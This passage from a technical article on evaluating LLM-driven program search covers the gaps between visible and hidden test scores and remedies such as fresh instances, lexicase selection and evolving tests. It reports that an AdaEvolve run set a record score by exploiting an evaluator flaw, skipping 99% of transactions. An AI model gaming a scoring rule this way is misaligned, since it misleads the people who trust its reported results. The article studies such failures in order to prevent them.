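| The lead survives every change of instances but not the independent check | A flaw in the scoring rule |

Scores on each instance are better for this purpose than ranks, which can hide a real change or magnify a small one.

The third pattern has two possible causes that the procedure does not separate. Scoring every program that set a visible record, as Pelleriti and colleagues did, can suggest which one applies. If the score on fresh instances rises for a while and then falls as the visible score keeps rising, the search has probably begun to fit the visible instances more closely. Anyone who uses these results to pick a different program needs new instances for the final report, because the fresh ones have now influenced the choice.

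The starting program can also be a poor control. For example, ALE-Agent generates about 1,000 programs per problem and judges them on 50 fixed cases. If a later search starts from the best of these programs and uses the same cases, the starting program's visible score is already too high. Its score will also fall on fresh cases, which will hide part of the new winner's drop. A textbook algorithm that nobody tuned on the original 50 cases is a useful second control.

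### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the company searching for a truck-loading rule scores a rule by the percentage of truck space it fills, and the visible instances are 200 batches of spring orders. The rule tries random arrangements within a time limit, so its score varies a little between runs. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Test | Starting program | Winner | Winner's lead |
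| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 visible spring batches, score during the search | 78 | 86 | 8 |
| The same 200 batches, run again | 78 | 85 | 7 |
| 1,000 fresh spring batches | 76 | 81 | 5 |
| 1,000 December batches | 74 | 75 | 1 |
| The same December batches, counting only loads that meet the weight limits | 73 | 70 | −3 |

The winner's score falls by 16 points from top to bottom. The starting program's score falls by 5, so about 5 of the winner's 16 points probably come from harder batches and the stricter rule. The other 11 are specific to the winner. Of these, random variation between runs accounts for 1 point, selection or overfitting on the visible batches for 2, the change to December orders for 4, and the missing check on weight for 4.

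The company should also check whether chance could explain the smaller steps. Suppose the difference between the two programs' scores has a standard deviation of 10 points from batch to batch. The standard error of the lead is then 10/√200 ≈ 0.71 on the visible batches and 10/√1,000 ≈ 0.32 on the fresh ones. The standard error of the change in the lead is √(0.71² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.78. The fall from 7 to 5 is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

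If the company had tested only on fresh spring batches, it would have kept the winner, which led there by a comfortable 5 points. The order reverses only when the weight limits count. More spring batches would not help with either of the two largest problems.

### Luck in the search itself

Scoring a program again shows how good that program is, but not how good the search method is, because another run of the same method might have found a much better or worse program. This variation remains even with a perfect evaluator and an infinitely large hidden test, and only more runs of the search can average it out.

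The 40 runs per method in *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026) show how large this variation can be. Oved and colleagues ran EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve on five tasks with the same language model, for 200 iterations per run. From the records, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs or iterations. The table shows four of the tasks, and higher scores are better.

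| Task | Runs | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data transfer between cloud regions (thousandths) | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn problem (hundredths) | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | 3.039 |
| | 40 | 3.523 | 3.388 | 3.498 |
| Scheduling for language-model servers | 1 | 26.254 | 26.240 | 26.285 |
| | 40 | 26.256 | 26.256 | 26.788 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1 | 4,255 | 4,229 | 4,766 |
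| | 40 | 4,386 | 4,973 | 21,277 |

On the first two tasks, AdaEvolve leads with one run per method, and EvoX leads with 40. A paper that ran each method once would usually rank a different method first than a paper that kept the best of many runs.

The number of iterations matters as well. On the server task, Oved and colleagues looked for the best way to divide about 800 proposals, a tenth of the full budget, among runs. The best split was four runs of 196 iterations for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 iterations for OpenEvolve. Comparing the two methods at any single setting therefore tends to disadvantage one of them.

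Each figure for 40 runs is the best result from those runs, so it depends on a single lucky run, and another 40 runs could produce a different order. The figures for one run are steadier because they are averages over all 40.

In transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's record score of 21,277 came from both a flaw in the scoring rule and luck in the search. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but not that every transaction appeared. The record program scheduled one transaction out of every 100 and skipped the rest. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick, so a study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of including at least one of them.

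The flaw probably also explains AdaEvolve's lead with one run. If both of those runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, which is below the averages for OpenEvolve and EvoX. OpenEvolve's best program also skipped about 45 of the 300 transactions. EvoX came last on the 40-run score, but its best program was the only one of the three that handled all 300.

Luck in the search also affects the EvoTrace results. If a framework has only one run on a problem, its private score depends on luck as well as the framework's quality. The opposite results on contest 024 are therefore weak evidence about OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve as methods, even apart from the possible failures.

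### Searches that did well on hidden tests

Other studies report more consistent gains on the hidden, private tests for the same ten contest problems. Lange and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on ALE-Agent's programs and improved their private test scores by about 2.3% on average.

The gain is small and may depend heavily on one problem. On contest 039, performance rose from 2,880 to 3,140. If the 2.3% refers to performance, it amounts to about 43 points per problem, given ALE-Agent's average of 1,879 in the original benchmark paper. Contest 039 alone would account for 26 of those points. Lange and colleagues note that the programs usually stayed close to ALE-Agent's original approach.

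The Organon study found larger gains. Organon is a search agent that can rewrite its own search method during a run, for example by changing how it picks programs to build on. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues compared it with three existing frameworks. All four were allowed 100 candidate programs per problem and used the same main language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each search chose its best program using 50 public cases, and the researchers then averaged three private evaluations of that program.

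| Method | Average private performance | Problems on which it beat the starting program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting programs | 1,875 | |
| OpenEvolve | 1,923 | 9 of 10 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2,008 | 10 of 10 |
| EvoX | 2,056 | 9 of 10 |
| Organon | 2,479 | 10 of 10 |

The only loss among the 40 results was 4 points, for OpenEvolve on contest 026, where Organon's program would have taken first place. Some of the gains for the other frameworks were tiny, such as OpenEvolve's single point on contest 025, but there were no severe losses like those in EvoTrace.

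EvoX had no successes in eight attempts in EvoTrace and nine in ten here. The newer language model may explain part of the difference, and repeated evaluation makes one unlucky timeout less damaging. Neither study varied these factors separately. The Organon results also don't rule out a large gap between the visible and private scores, because the visible score may have risen much more.

Live contests provide another kind of evidence, because their problems are new to the language models. On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 human participants. According to Sakana AI, which built the agent, it made 4,773 calls to two language models during the four-hour contest, at a total cost of about $1,300. The task was to plan the production of machines that make apples and machines that build those machines. ALE-Agent's program made large changes to whole production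 plans, an approach the problem's author had not anticipated.

This was a short contest, so ALE-Agent could probably see its scores on the deciding cases and submit again. It made its first submission after two hours. If it had to wait five minutes between submissions, as in contest 032, it could have made only about 24 more, so it must have done nearly all of its selection on its own test cases. This was also its first win after several contests, and an agent's best result overstates its usual level. Its rating over all its contests would place it 66th among active users.

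A later contest, the heuristic division of AtCoder's 2026 World Tour Finals, was a stricter test. Under AtCoder's rules, a system test on new inputs decided the final, so fitting the provisional cases would not have helped. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model beat every human finalist. A year earlier, an OpenAI model had led for most of the final and come second.

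OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where solutions are either right or wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes that system as a model with a small amount of added software for using more computing power, and doesn't mention a search that selects programs by score. These wins therefore show what AI systems can achieve on hidden tests, but they may be weak evidence about program search.

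## Changing the search to reduce the gap

Once rescoring has shown where a gap comes from, researchers can reduce it in the next search by changing the instances, the evaluator, the form of the programs or the method of choosing the winner. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from genetic programming, an older method that edits programs at random instead of asking a language model for edits.

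### More instances for each program

The simplest way to reduce luck in the visible score is to run each program on more instances. Four times as many instances halve the noise, but with a fixed budget the search can then try only a quarter as many programs. The formulas for the winner's curse show when this is worth doing. Suppose, as before, that true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the budget covers 1,000 programs, each scored with 20 points of noise.

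| Programs | Noise | Winner's expected visible lead | Part that is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20 | 92 | 46 |
| 250 | 10 | 63 | 50 |
| 63 | 5 | 48 | 45 |

With 250 programs, the search finds a slightly better program than with 1,000, and that program's score is too high by 13 points instead of 46. The calculation treats the programs as independent, but in a real search they build on one another, so generating fewer programs also leaves fewer steps in which they can improve.

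In Hu and Tang's experiment with rewritten instructions, the average overstatement almost disappeared when the test set grew from 16 to 256 items.

### Fresh instances in every round

A search can also draw new instances in each round. A constant that happens to suit one round's instances then has no advantage in the next, so these chance gains don't accumulate. However, the scores become noisier because each depends on the instances drawn that round.

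The method works only if the search also scores its old programs again. Suppose a program with a true score of 80 scores 86 on a lucky batch. If the search keeps the 86, a later program with a true score of 83 will usually lose to it. The search can avoid this by running the current best program and its challengers on the same new batch. This doubles the number of evaluations when there is one challenger per round, but adds only 5% when there are twenty.

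In *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection*, Helmuth and Spector (2021) ran genetic programming on 12 introductory programming problems, using a new tenth of the training cases (10 to 25 cases) in each generation. A run succeeded only if it produced a program that passed all the training cases and then all of a larger unseen set. On average, 76 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with about 65 when every generation used the whole training set and 26 when every generation used the same ten cases. The comparison with ten fixed cases favors the changing samples, which eventually cover the whole training set.

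Helmuth and Spector also calculated what share of the programs that passed all the training cases also passed the unseen ones. Across 26 problems, this share did not differ significantly between runs that used a new quarter of the training cases each time and runs that used them all, so the success rates above are not evidence that fresh samples reduced overfitting. Helmuth and Spector conclude that sampling helped mainly because it let the search test more programs with the same number of program executions.

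In symbolic regression, where the task is to find a formula that fits numerical data, sampling the training cases did reduce the gap. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compared searches that used all the training cases with searches that drew 10% of them in each generation. Both ran for the same number of generations, so the sampled searches used far fewer evaluations. In most settings, the difference between test and training error was smaller with sampling. The benefit was larger on problems with more input variables, and on a problem with only five, sampling increased the test error.

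The two results may differ because the studies define success differently. A formula can fit the noise in its training data more and more closely, while a program that must pass every training case exactly has less opportunity to do so. Most program searches with language models use graded scores, which makes them more like symbolic regression in this respect, but neither study used a language model.

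### Down-sampled lexicase selection

The method that Helmuth and Spector tested changes the choice of parents as well as the instances. Ordinary selection compares programs by their average score. Lexicase selection compares them on one case at a time, in random order, and the down-sampled version works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the training cases for this generation.
2. Run every program on the sample and record a separate score for each case.
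3. To choose a parent, shuffle the sampled cases.
4. Take the first case and discard every program that does not have the best score on it.
5. Do the same with the next case and the remaining programs, and continue until one program is left. If the cases run out first, pick one of the survivors at random.
6. Shuffle the cases again for the next parent. Once there are enough parents, create the new programs and draw a new sample.

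Three truck-loading rules illustrate the difference. The numbers are the percentage of space each rule fills on three batches.

| Rule | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 95 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 95 | 70 | 75 |

Selection by average score favours A. Lexicase selection makes each rule a parent a third of the time, because each is best on one batch. B and C may contain ideas that a later program can combine, and selecting only by average score may drop them.

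In this example, no two rules tie for best, so the first case in the shuffled order determines the choice. This usually happens when scores are fine-grained, so Geiger and colleagues used a variant called ε-lexicase, which also keeps programs that score close to the best.

The sample can be small. Helmuth and Spector got average success rates between 76% and 80% with samples of 2%, 5%, 10%, 17.5% and 25%. At 1%, some problems had only one case per generation, and the method became unreliable. If the right answer is true or false, about half of the programs that answer at random will pass one case. The system then has to check all those programs on the full training set, which uses up the time that sampling saved.

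A random sample can also leave out an important case for many generations. In *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023) choose cases that distinguish between programs. They run 1% of the parents on all the training cases and measure the distance between two cases by how many of these parents solve one but not the other. Starting from a random case, they repeatedly add the case farthest from its nearest neighbour in the sample. Repeating the measurement only every 10 or 100 generations keeps the extra computation small.

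On one problem, counting the odd numbers in a list, choosing informative training cases raised the share of runs that passed 1,000 unseen cases from about a quarter to nearly all. In a second genetic programming system, only one of the tested settings significantly improved on random samples. On another problem, informed samples did worse than random ones, which Boldi and colleagues attribute to programs that passed the training cases but failed the unseen ones. Choosing informative cases can therefore widen the gap. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023), which also compared selection methods, found that sampling helped or made no difference in most combinations.

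*Exploring the Effect of Genetic Improvement for Large Language Models-Generated Code* (Pinna, Ravalico and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to code from language models. A model wrote ten programs for each problem, and genetic programming then edited them for 100 generations, using 50 of the 1,000 training cases in each. On a problem about counting out coins, GPT-4's original programs passed none of the 1,000 test cases. The median pass rate rose to 62% after a search with lexicase selection and to 10% after one with ordinary selection. The lexicase search also used a finer-grained score, so the difference may not be due to selection alone. In preliminary experiments, sampling the training cases made the search much faster without significantly changing the quality of the results.

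### Instances built to defeat the current programs

Random samples from one source rarely include the inputs on which a specialised program fails, but a second search can look for them. In Liu and colleagues' RAISE system, a language model evolves packing rules while an inner loop, which uses no language model, searches for the instances on which each rule does worst. The inner search addresses the distribution term of the gap. On exponentially distributed item sizes, the ordinary evolved rule had done far worse than best fit, while the RAISE rule did slightly better than best fit.

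*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) describes Robusta, a system in which an analysis tool finds inputs on which the current heuristic does badly and explains why. The language model then writes specialised strategies for different regions of the input space. The resulting heuristics had about 28 times better worst-case performance than FunSearch's, and their average performance also improved. The 28-fold improvement was measured on fully hidden tests only if the worst cases in the final comparison did not come from the tool that guided the search.

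Hard instances can also help choose between two finished programs. In MOSAIC, Gungordu and colleagues first look for instances on which program B clearly beats program A. If they find none, A wins. Otherwise, they look for instances on which A clearly beats B, and if they find none, B wins. When both searches succeed, each program is better on some instances, and the choice depends on which kind the user expects.

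The second search takes additional compute and can lead the first to worse programs. An adversary that can generate any orders for the truck-loading company could produce batches that no customer would ever send, and a rule tuned to them might do worse on ordinary days. The adversary therefore needs to be limited to realistic instances. It also makes sense to keep a random sample from the expected source in the visible set and to record the score on that sample separately.

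### Tests that evolve with the programs

For tasks that have a description but no tests, *CoCoEvo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write both the programs and the tests, then evolves the two together. Because the model's tests can be wrong, the system scores the programs and the tests by how well they agree with each other.

Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group. The fitness of each member is

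√(number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

Suppose four correct programs all pass the same seven of ten tests, and the other three tests are wrong. Each of the four programs has a fitness of √4 × 7 = 14. A faulty program that passes nine tests, with no other program passing the same nine, has a fitness of √1 × 9 = 9, although it would rank first if the search just counted passes.

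CoCoEvo scores each test for confidence, which is higher when fitter programs pass it, and for discrimination, which is highest when half the programs pass it. It keeps tests that no other test beats on both scores, and drops those with below-average confidence. It then shows the model the best program, marks the lines that no test has run, and asks for more tests.

Li and colleagues used 80 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, with an average of 644 hidden tests each. Their search, using the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 55.75% of the problems with evolving tests and 51.75% with fixed tests. Picking one of the model's programs at random solved 44.00%. Evolving the tests therefore added 4 points, or about three problems out of 80, which is weak evidence on its own.

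Another change tested in the same study had a much larger effect. When the search favoured tests that many programs failed, it solved only 37.00% of the problems, 15 problems fewer than the full method. Every program fails a test with an impossible expected answer, so such a test gets the best possible score under this rule. Faulty tests came to dominate, and the programs no longer received useful feedback.

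Agreement between programs and tests doesn't guarantee correctness either. If nine of ten programs share a misreading of the task, and seven tests contain the same misreading, each of the nine has a fitness of √9 × 7 = 21. They would score higher than the four correct programs in the earlier example. This can easily happen when one model writes both the programs and the tests, and a few tests checked by a person would help to expose the misreading.

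### Cheap proxies for an expensive evaluator

In some fields, a single evaluation takes hours or days, so a search may have time for only a few dozen. A faster model that predicts the real score can screen candidates, but the search will favor candidates that the model overrates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Janus* with variants of a fluorescent protein. They trained such a model on variants close to the natural protein and then left it unchanged. As the search moved away from those variants, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

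Janus updates its proxies during the search:

1. A language model writes proxy evaluators as short programs, using what it knows about the field. A proxy for battery charging might include a term for peak temperature.
2. Janus adjusts the numbers in each proxy to fit the real results so far, and keeps the proxies that are best at identifying the top programs.
3. The proxies score new candidates. Janus gives priority to those with high predicted scores, but also to those that are unusual or hard to predict.
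4. The real evaluator runs the chosen candidates. Only programs with a valid real score can become parents or take the lead.
5. Janus gives more weight to the proxies that recommended good candidates, and periodically has the model rewrite the proxies.

It also sends some candidates straight to the real evaluator, in case all the proxies share a blind spot.

The researchers compared Janus with a similar search without proxies on five design tasks, with three runs each. Janus needed on average 59.1% fewer real evaluations to reach 99% of the other search's final improvement. The reduction ranged from 40 evaluations instead of 48 for an optical device to 5 instead of 29 for an inventory policy. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation. On the battery task, needing fewer evaluations roughly offset this, so Janus ran fewer simulations but used a similar number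 of tokens, about 640,000 compared with 600,000 for the other search.

These figures are all visible scores, because the same real evaluator both selected the programs and produced their final results. For a program that controls network traffic, for example, it averaged six simulations with fixed random seeds. It is therefore unknown whether Janus narrows or widens the gap, although running the final programs on other seeds would show this. There was a hidden test of the proxies, using 40 later candidates that were not used to fit them. The evolved proxies ranked the top programs much more accurately than the original ones in all three tasks examined.

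### An evaluator that evolves once and then stays fixed

A search can also fail because its evaluator gives too little guidance. A robot needs 15 correct moves to move a tower of four blocks one at a time, so nearly every early program will fail. An evaluator that measures only success or failure would give all the failed programs zero. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write an evaluator that gives credit for partial progress.

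MEMENTO first runs an initial robot program for ten episodes. The model writes eight evaluators to score those episodes, and a majority vote of ten separate language-model judgements selects the best one. The model then writes eight variations of the winner. After five such rounds, the evaluator stays fixed and the search for a better robot program begins. That search uses only the evaluator's scores and feedback. The researchers separately record whether each program completes the task, and they can check the evaluator against this hidden score.

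The final programs' evaluator scores agreed well with their completion rates. For the tower task, the average score was 0.99 and the programs completed the task in 97% of episodes. For a household task in simulated kitchens, the figures were 0.98 and 100%. When the search used an evaluator that the model had written in one attempt, the final scores of 0.42 and 0.33 came from partial credit, and no program ever completed either task.

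MEMENTO also shows why a good evaluator is not enough. Programs evolved in three kitchens completed the household task in 78% of new kitchens, while programs evolved in only one kitchen succeeded in two or three of 29. Both sets of programs had excellent evaluator scores, so the difference appeared only when they were tested in new kitchens.

A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable during the search, but its designers base it on the behaviour of one early program. Later programs may fail in ways that never occurred in those first ten episodes. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest evolving the evaluator again from later failures, but they have not tested this. It would change the meaning of the score, so the search would have to rescore its old programs.

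An evolved evaluator can be wrong because its tests contain errors, because the programs no longer resemble the data it was built on, or because it rewards steps that do not lead to success. Each problem adds to the scoring-rule term of the gap. The common safeguard is a set of trusted outcomes that the evolving evaluator cannot change, such as Janus's real evaluations or MEMENTO's record of completed tasks.

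### Shorter programs and earlier stopping

A search can discourage overfitting by penalising complexity. The simplest rule subtracts a fixed amount from the visible score for each line of code or each numerical constant. At 0.1 points per constant, 20 extra constants lower a program's score by 2 points. Penalising constants is better than penalising length, since a long program may consist mostly of standard algorithms. FunSearch uses a milder rule that favours the shorter program only when the results are identical.

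The evidence for such penalties is indirect. Helmuth and Spector automatically simplify each program before testing it on unseen cases, and they cite an earlier study in which simplification improved generalisation. Geiger and colleagues found that sampling the training cases reduced both the gap and code growth, but the shorter code may not have caused the smaller gap. None of these experiments compares hidden scores with and without a penalty in a language-model search. A penalty that is too high also removes code that handles rare but real cases.

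Early stopping deals with a search that keeps improving its visible score after its hidden score has peaked. Every ten rounds, for example, the researchers score the current best program on instances that the search does not use, and they stop when that score has not improved for several checks. Chance alone can produce a few bad checks in a row, so it is safer, if the budget allows, to let the search finish and then return the program from the best checkpoint.

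The evidence for stopping a program search early or going back to an earlier program is mixed. Some private scores in EvoTrace fell during the search, so going back to an earlier program could have helped. In AIRA₂, test performance kept rising, so stopping early would have lost part of the gain.

### Choosing the winner on separate instances

Many studies use separate sets of instances for searching and testing. *EPOCH* (2026), which presents a method for evolving heuristics, describes it as standard practice to run the search only on a training set, then score the program with the best training result on held-out sets. Its training set for bin packing has just four instances. The held-out score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen program's performance, but luck on the four training instances can still determine which program is chosen.

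A third set makes the choice more reliable. Before the search starts, the researchers divide the instances into a search set, a selection set and a report set.

1. Run the whole search on the search set.
2. Take the best *k* programs, say ten, preferably from different lines of descent. Ten near-copies of one program would probably share its weaknesses.
3. Score all ten, along with a simple baseline, on the selection set. Choose the best.
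4. Score the chosen program and the baseline on the report set, once, and publish that result.

The report set is needed because the winner's curse also applies when choosing among ten programs. If the programs are equally good and each score has independent noise of 1 point, the top scorer will look about 1.5 points better than it is.

Besides reducing the effect of luck, the selection set can account for the change in season and the missing rule if the truck-loading company fills it with December orders and enforces the weight limits. In the invented example from the previous section, the company would then have seen that its evolved rule was worse than the starting program.

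Setting instances aside for the final choice leaves the search with fewer to learn from, unless a generator can supply more. The measured benefit varies. In AIRA₂, choosing the final program on unused data instead of the search data made little difference, because the search had hardly overfitted. The benefit is probably larger when a search scores thousands of programs on a few dozen instances, but this has not been measured.

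A user who can run several programs on each new input and compare their answers may not need to choose a single program. *EPOCH* also reports results for a group of programs, taking the best answer for each instance. This multiplies the running time and works only when the user can measure an answer's quality before using it, as with the four cell sizes in FunSearch's fishing program.

### How many instances a comparison needs

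To compare two programs, researchers should run both on the same instances and calculate the difference on each one. The number of instances they need is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / difference to detect)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the programs are equally good. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. If the differences have a standard deviation of 100 and the smallest difference that matters is 20, then n ≈ 7.85 × 5² ≈ 196. Detecting a difference of 10 would take four times as many instances, or 785.

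In the fishing contest AHC 039, the evolved program's score had a standard deviation of 424.4 across maps. If a rival program's score varies as much and the two scores on the same map have a correlation of 0.9, their differences have a standard deviation of about 190. Detecting a difference of 35 points per map, about 1%, then takes roughly 230 maps with pairing, compared with about 2,300 maps for each program if they run on separate maps. On the same assumptions, confirming TTT-Discover's total lead of 65 points over the best human entry would take about 1.5 million paired maps.

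Comparing ten candidates with a baseline makes a false alarm more likely than a single comparison does. A cautious remedy is to allow a risk of only 0.5% for each comparison, which raises the factor from 7.85 to about 13.3 and the number of instances needed from 196 to 333. The visible instances can provide a first estimate of the standard deviation. The formula is unreliable if a program fails completely on one instance in a hundred, because a small sample may contain no failures.

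### Why the selection set wears out

Suppose the company is disappointed by the selection scores, changes the prompt and starts the search again. The selection set has influenced the new search, even if no program ran on it during that search. If the company repeats this ten times and keeps the winner with the best selection score, it has added another round of selection on the same instances.

If the difference between two finalists has a standard deviation of 10 points per batch, then over 200 batches the luck in each finalist's average score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good finalists would look almost 0.8 points better than it is, on average. This error is modest, but it grows faster if each new search starts from the program that did best on the selection set, because small lucky advantages can then accumulate from one search to the next,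 as they do under adaptive reuse within a single search.

A company that can generate instances can draw a new selection set for each restart and add the old one to the search set. A company that relies on past orders has to wait for new orders or limit what it learns each time it uses the selection set, for example with a reusable holdout. If a poor result on the report set leads to another search, the report set has become a selection set, and the next report needs new instances.

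### Which remedy fits which cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence from hidden scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More instances per program | Luck in the visible scores | Overstatement almost disappeared for rewritten instructions |
| Fresh instances each round, with old programs rescored | Overfitting through reuse of the same instances | Smaller gap in symbolic regression, no significant change in program synthesis |
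| Down-sampled lexicase selection | Loss of programs that are good on unusual instances | More programs that pass unseen tests, mainly because the search can try more |
| Instances built to defeat current programs | Shift in distribution | Better results on one new distribution of item sizes and in worst cases |
| Tests that evolve with programs (CoCoEvo) | Missing or weak tests | 4 points more problems solved, but a large loss if the search rewards tests for being hard |
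| Updated proxies (Janus) | Too few real evaluations, and errors in a fixed proxy | None for the final programs |
| An evaluator that evolves first (MEMENTO) | A score that gives too little guidance | Task success rose from zero to at least 97% |
| Penalties for length or constants | Overfitting through tuned details | Indirect only |
| Early stopping | Overfitting late in a search | No direct test, and AIRA₂ was still improving |
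| Search, selection and report sets | Winner's curse in the final choice and the published score | Little effect on the choice in AIRA₂ |
| A private evaluator, as in EvoTrias | Fitting programs to instances in the source code | Smaller gap, but lower scores on new signals of the same kinds |
| Correctness gates | Fast or high-scoring programs that give wrong answers | Depends on which errors the gate tests for |
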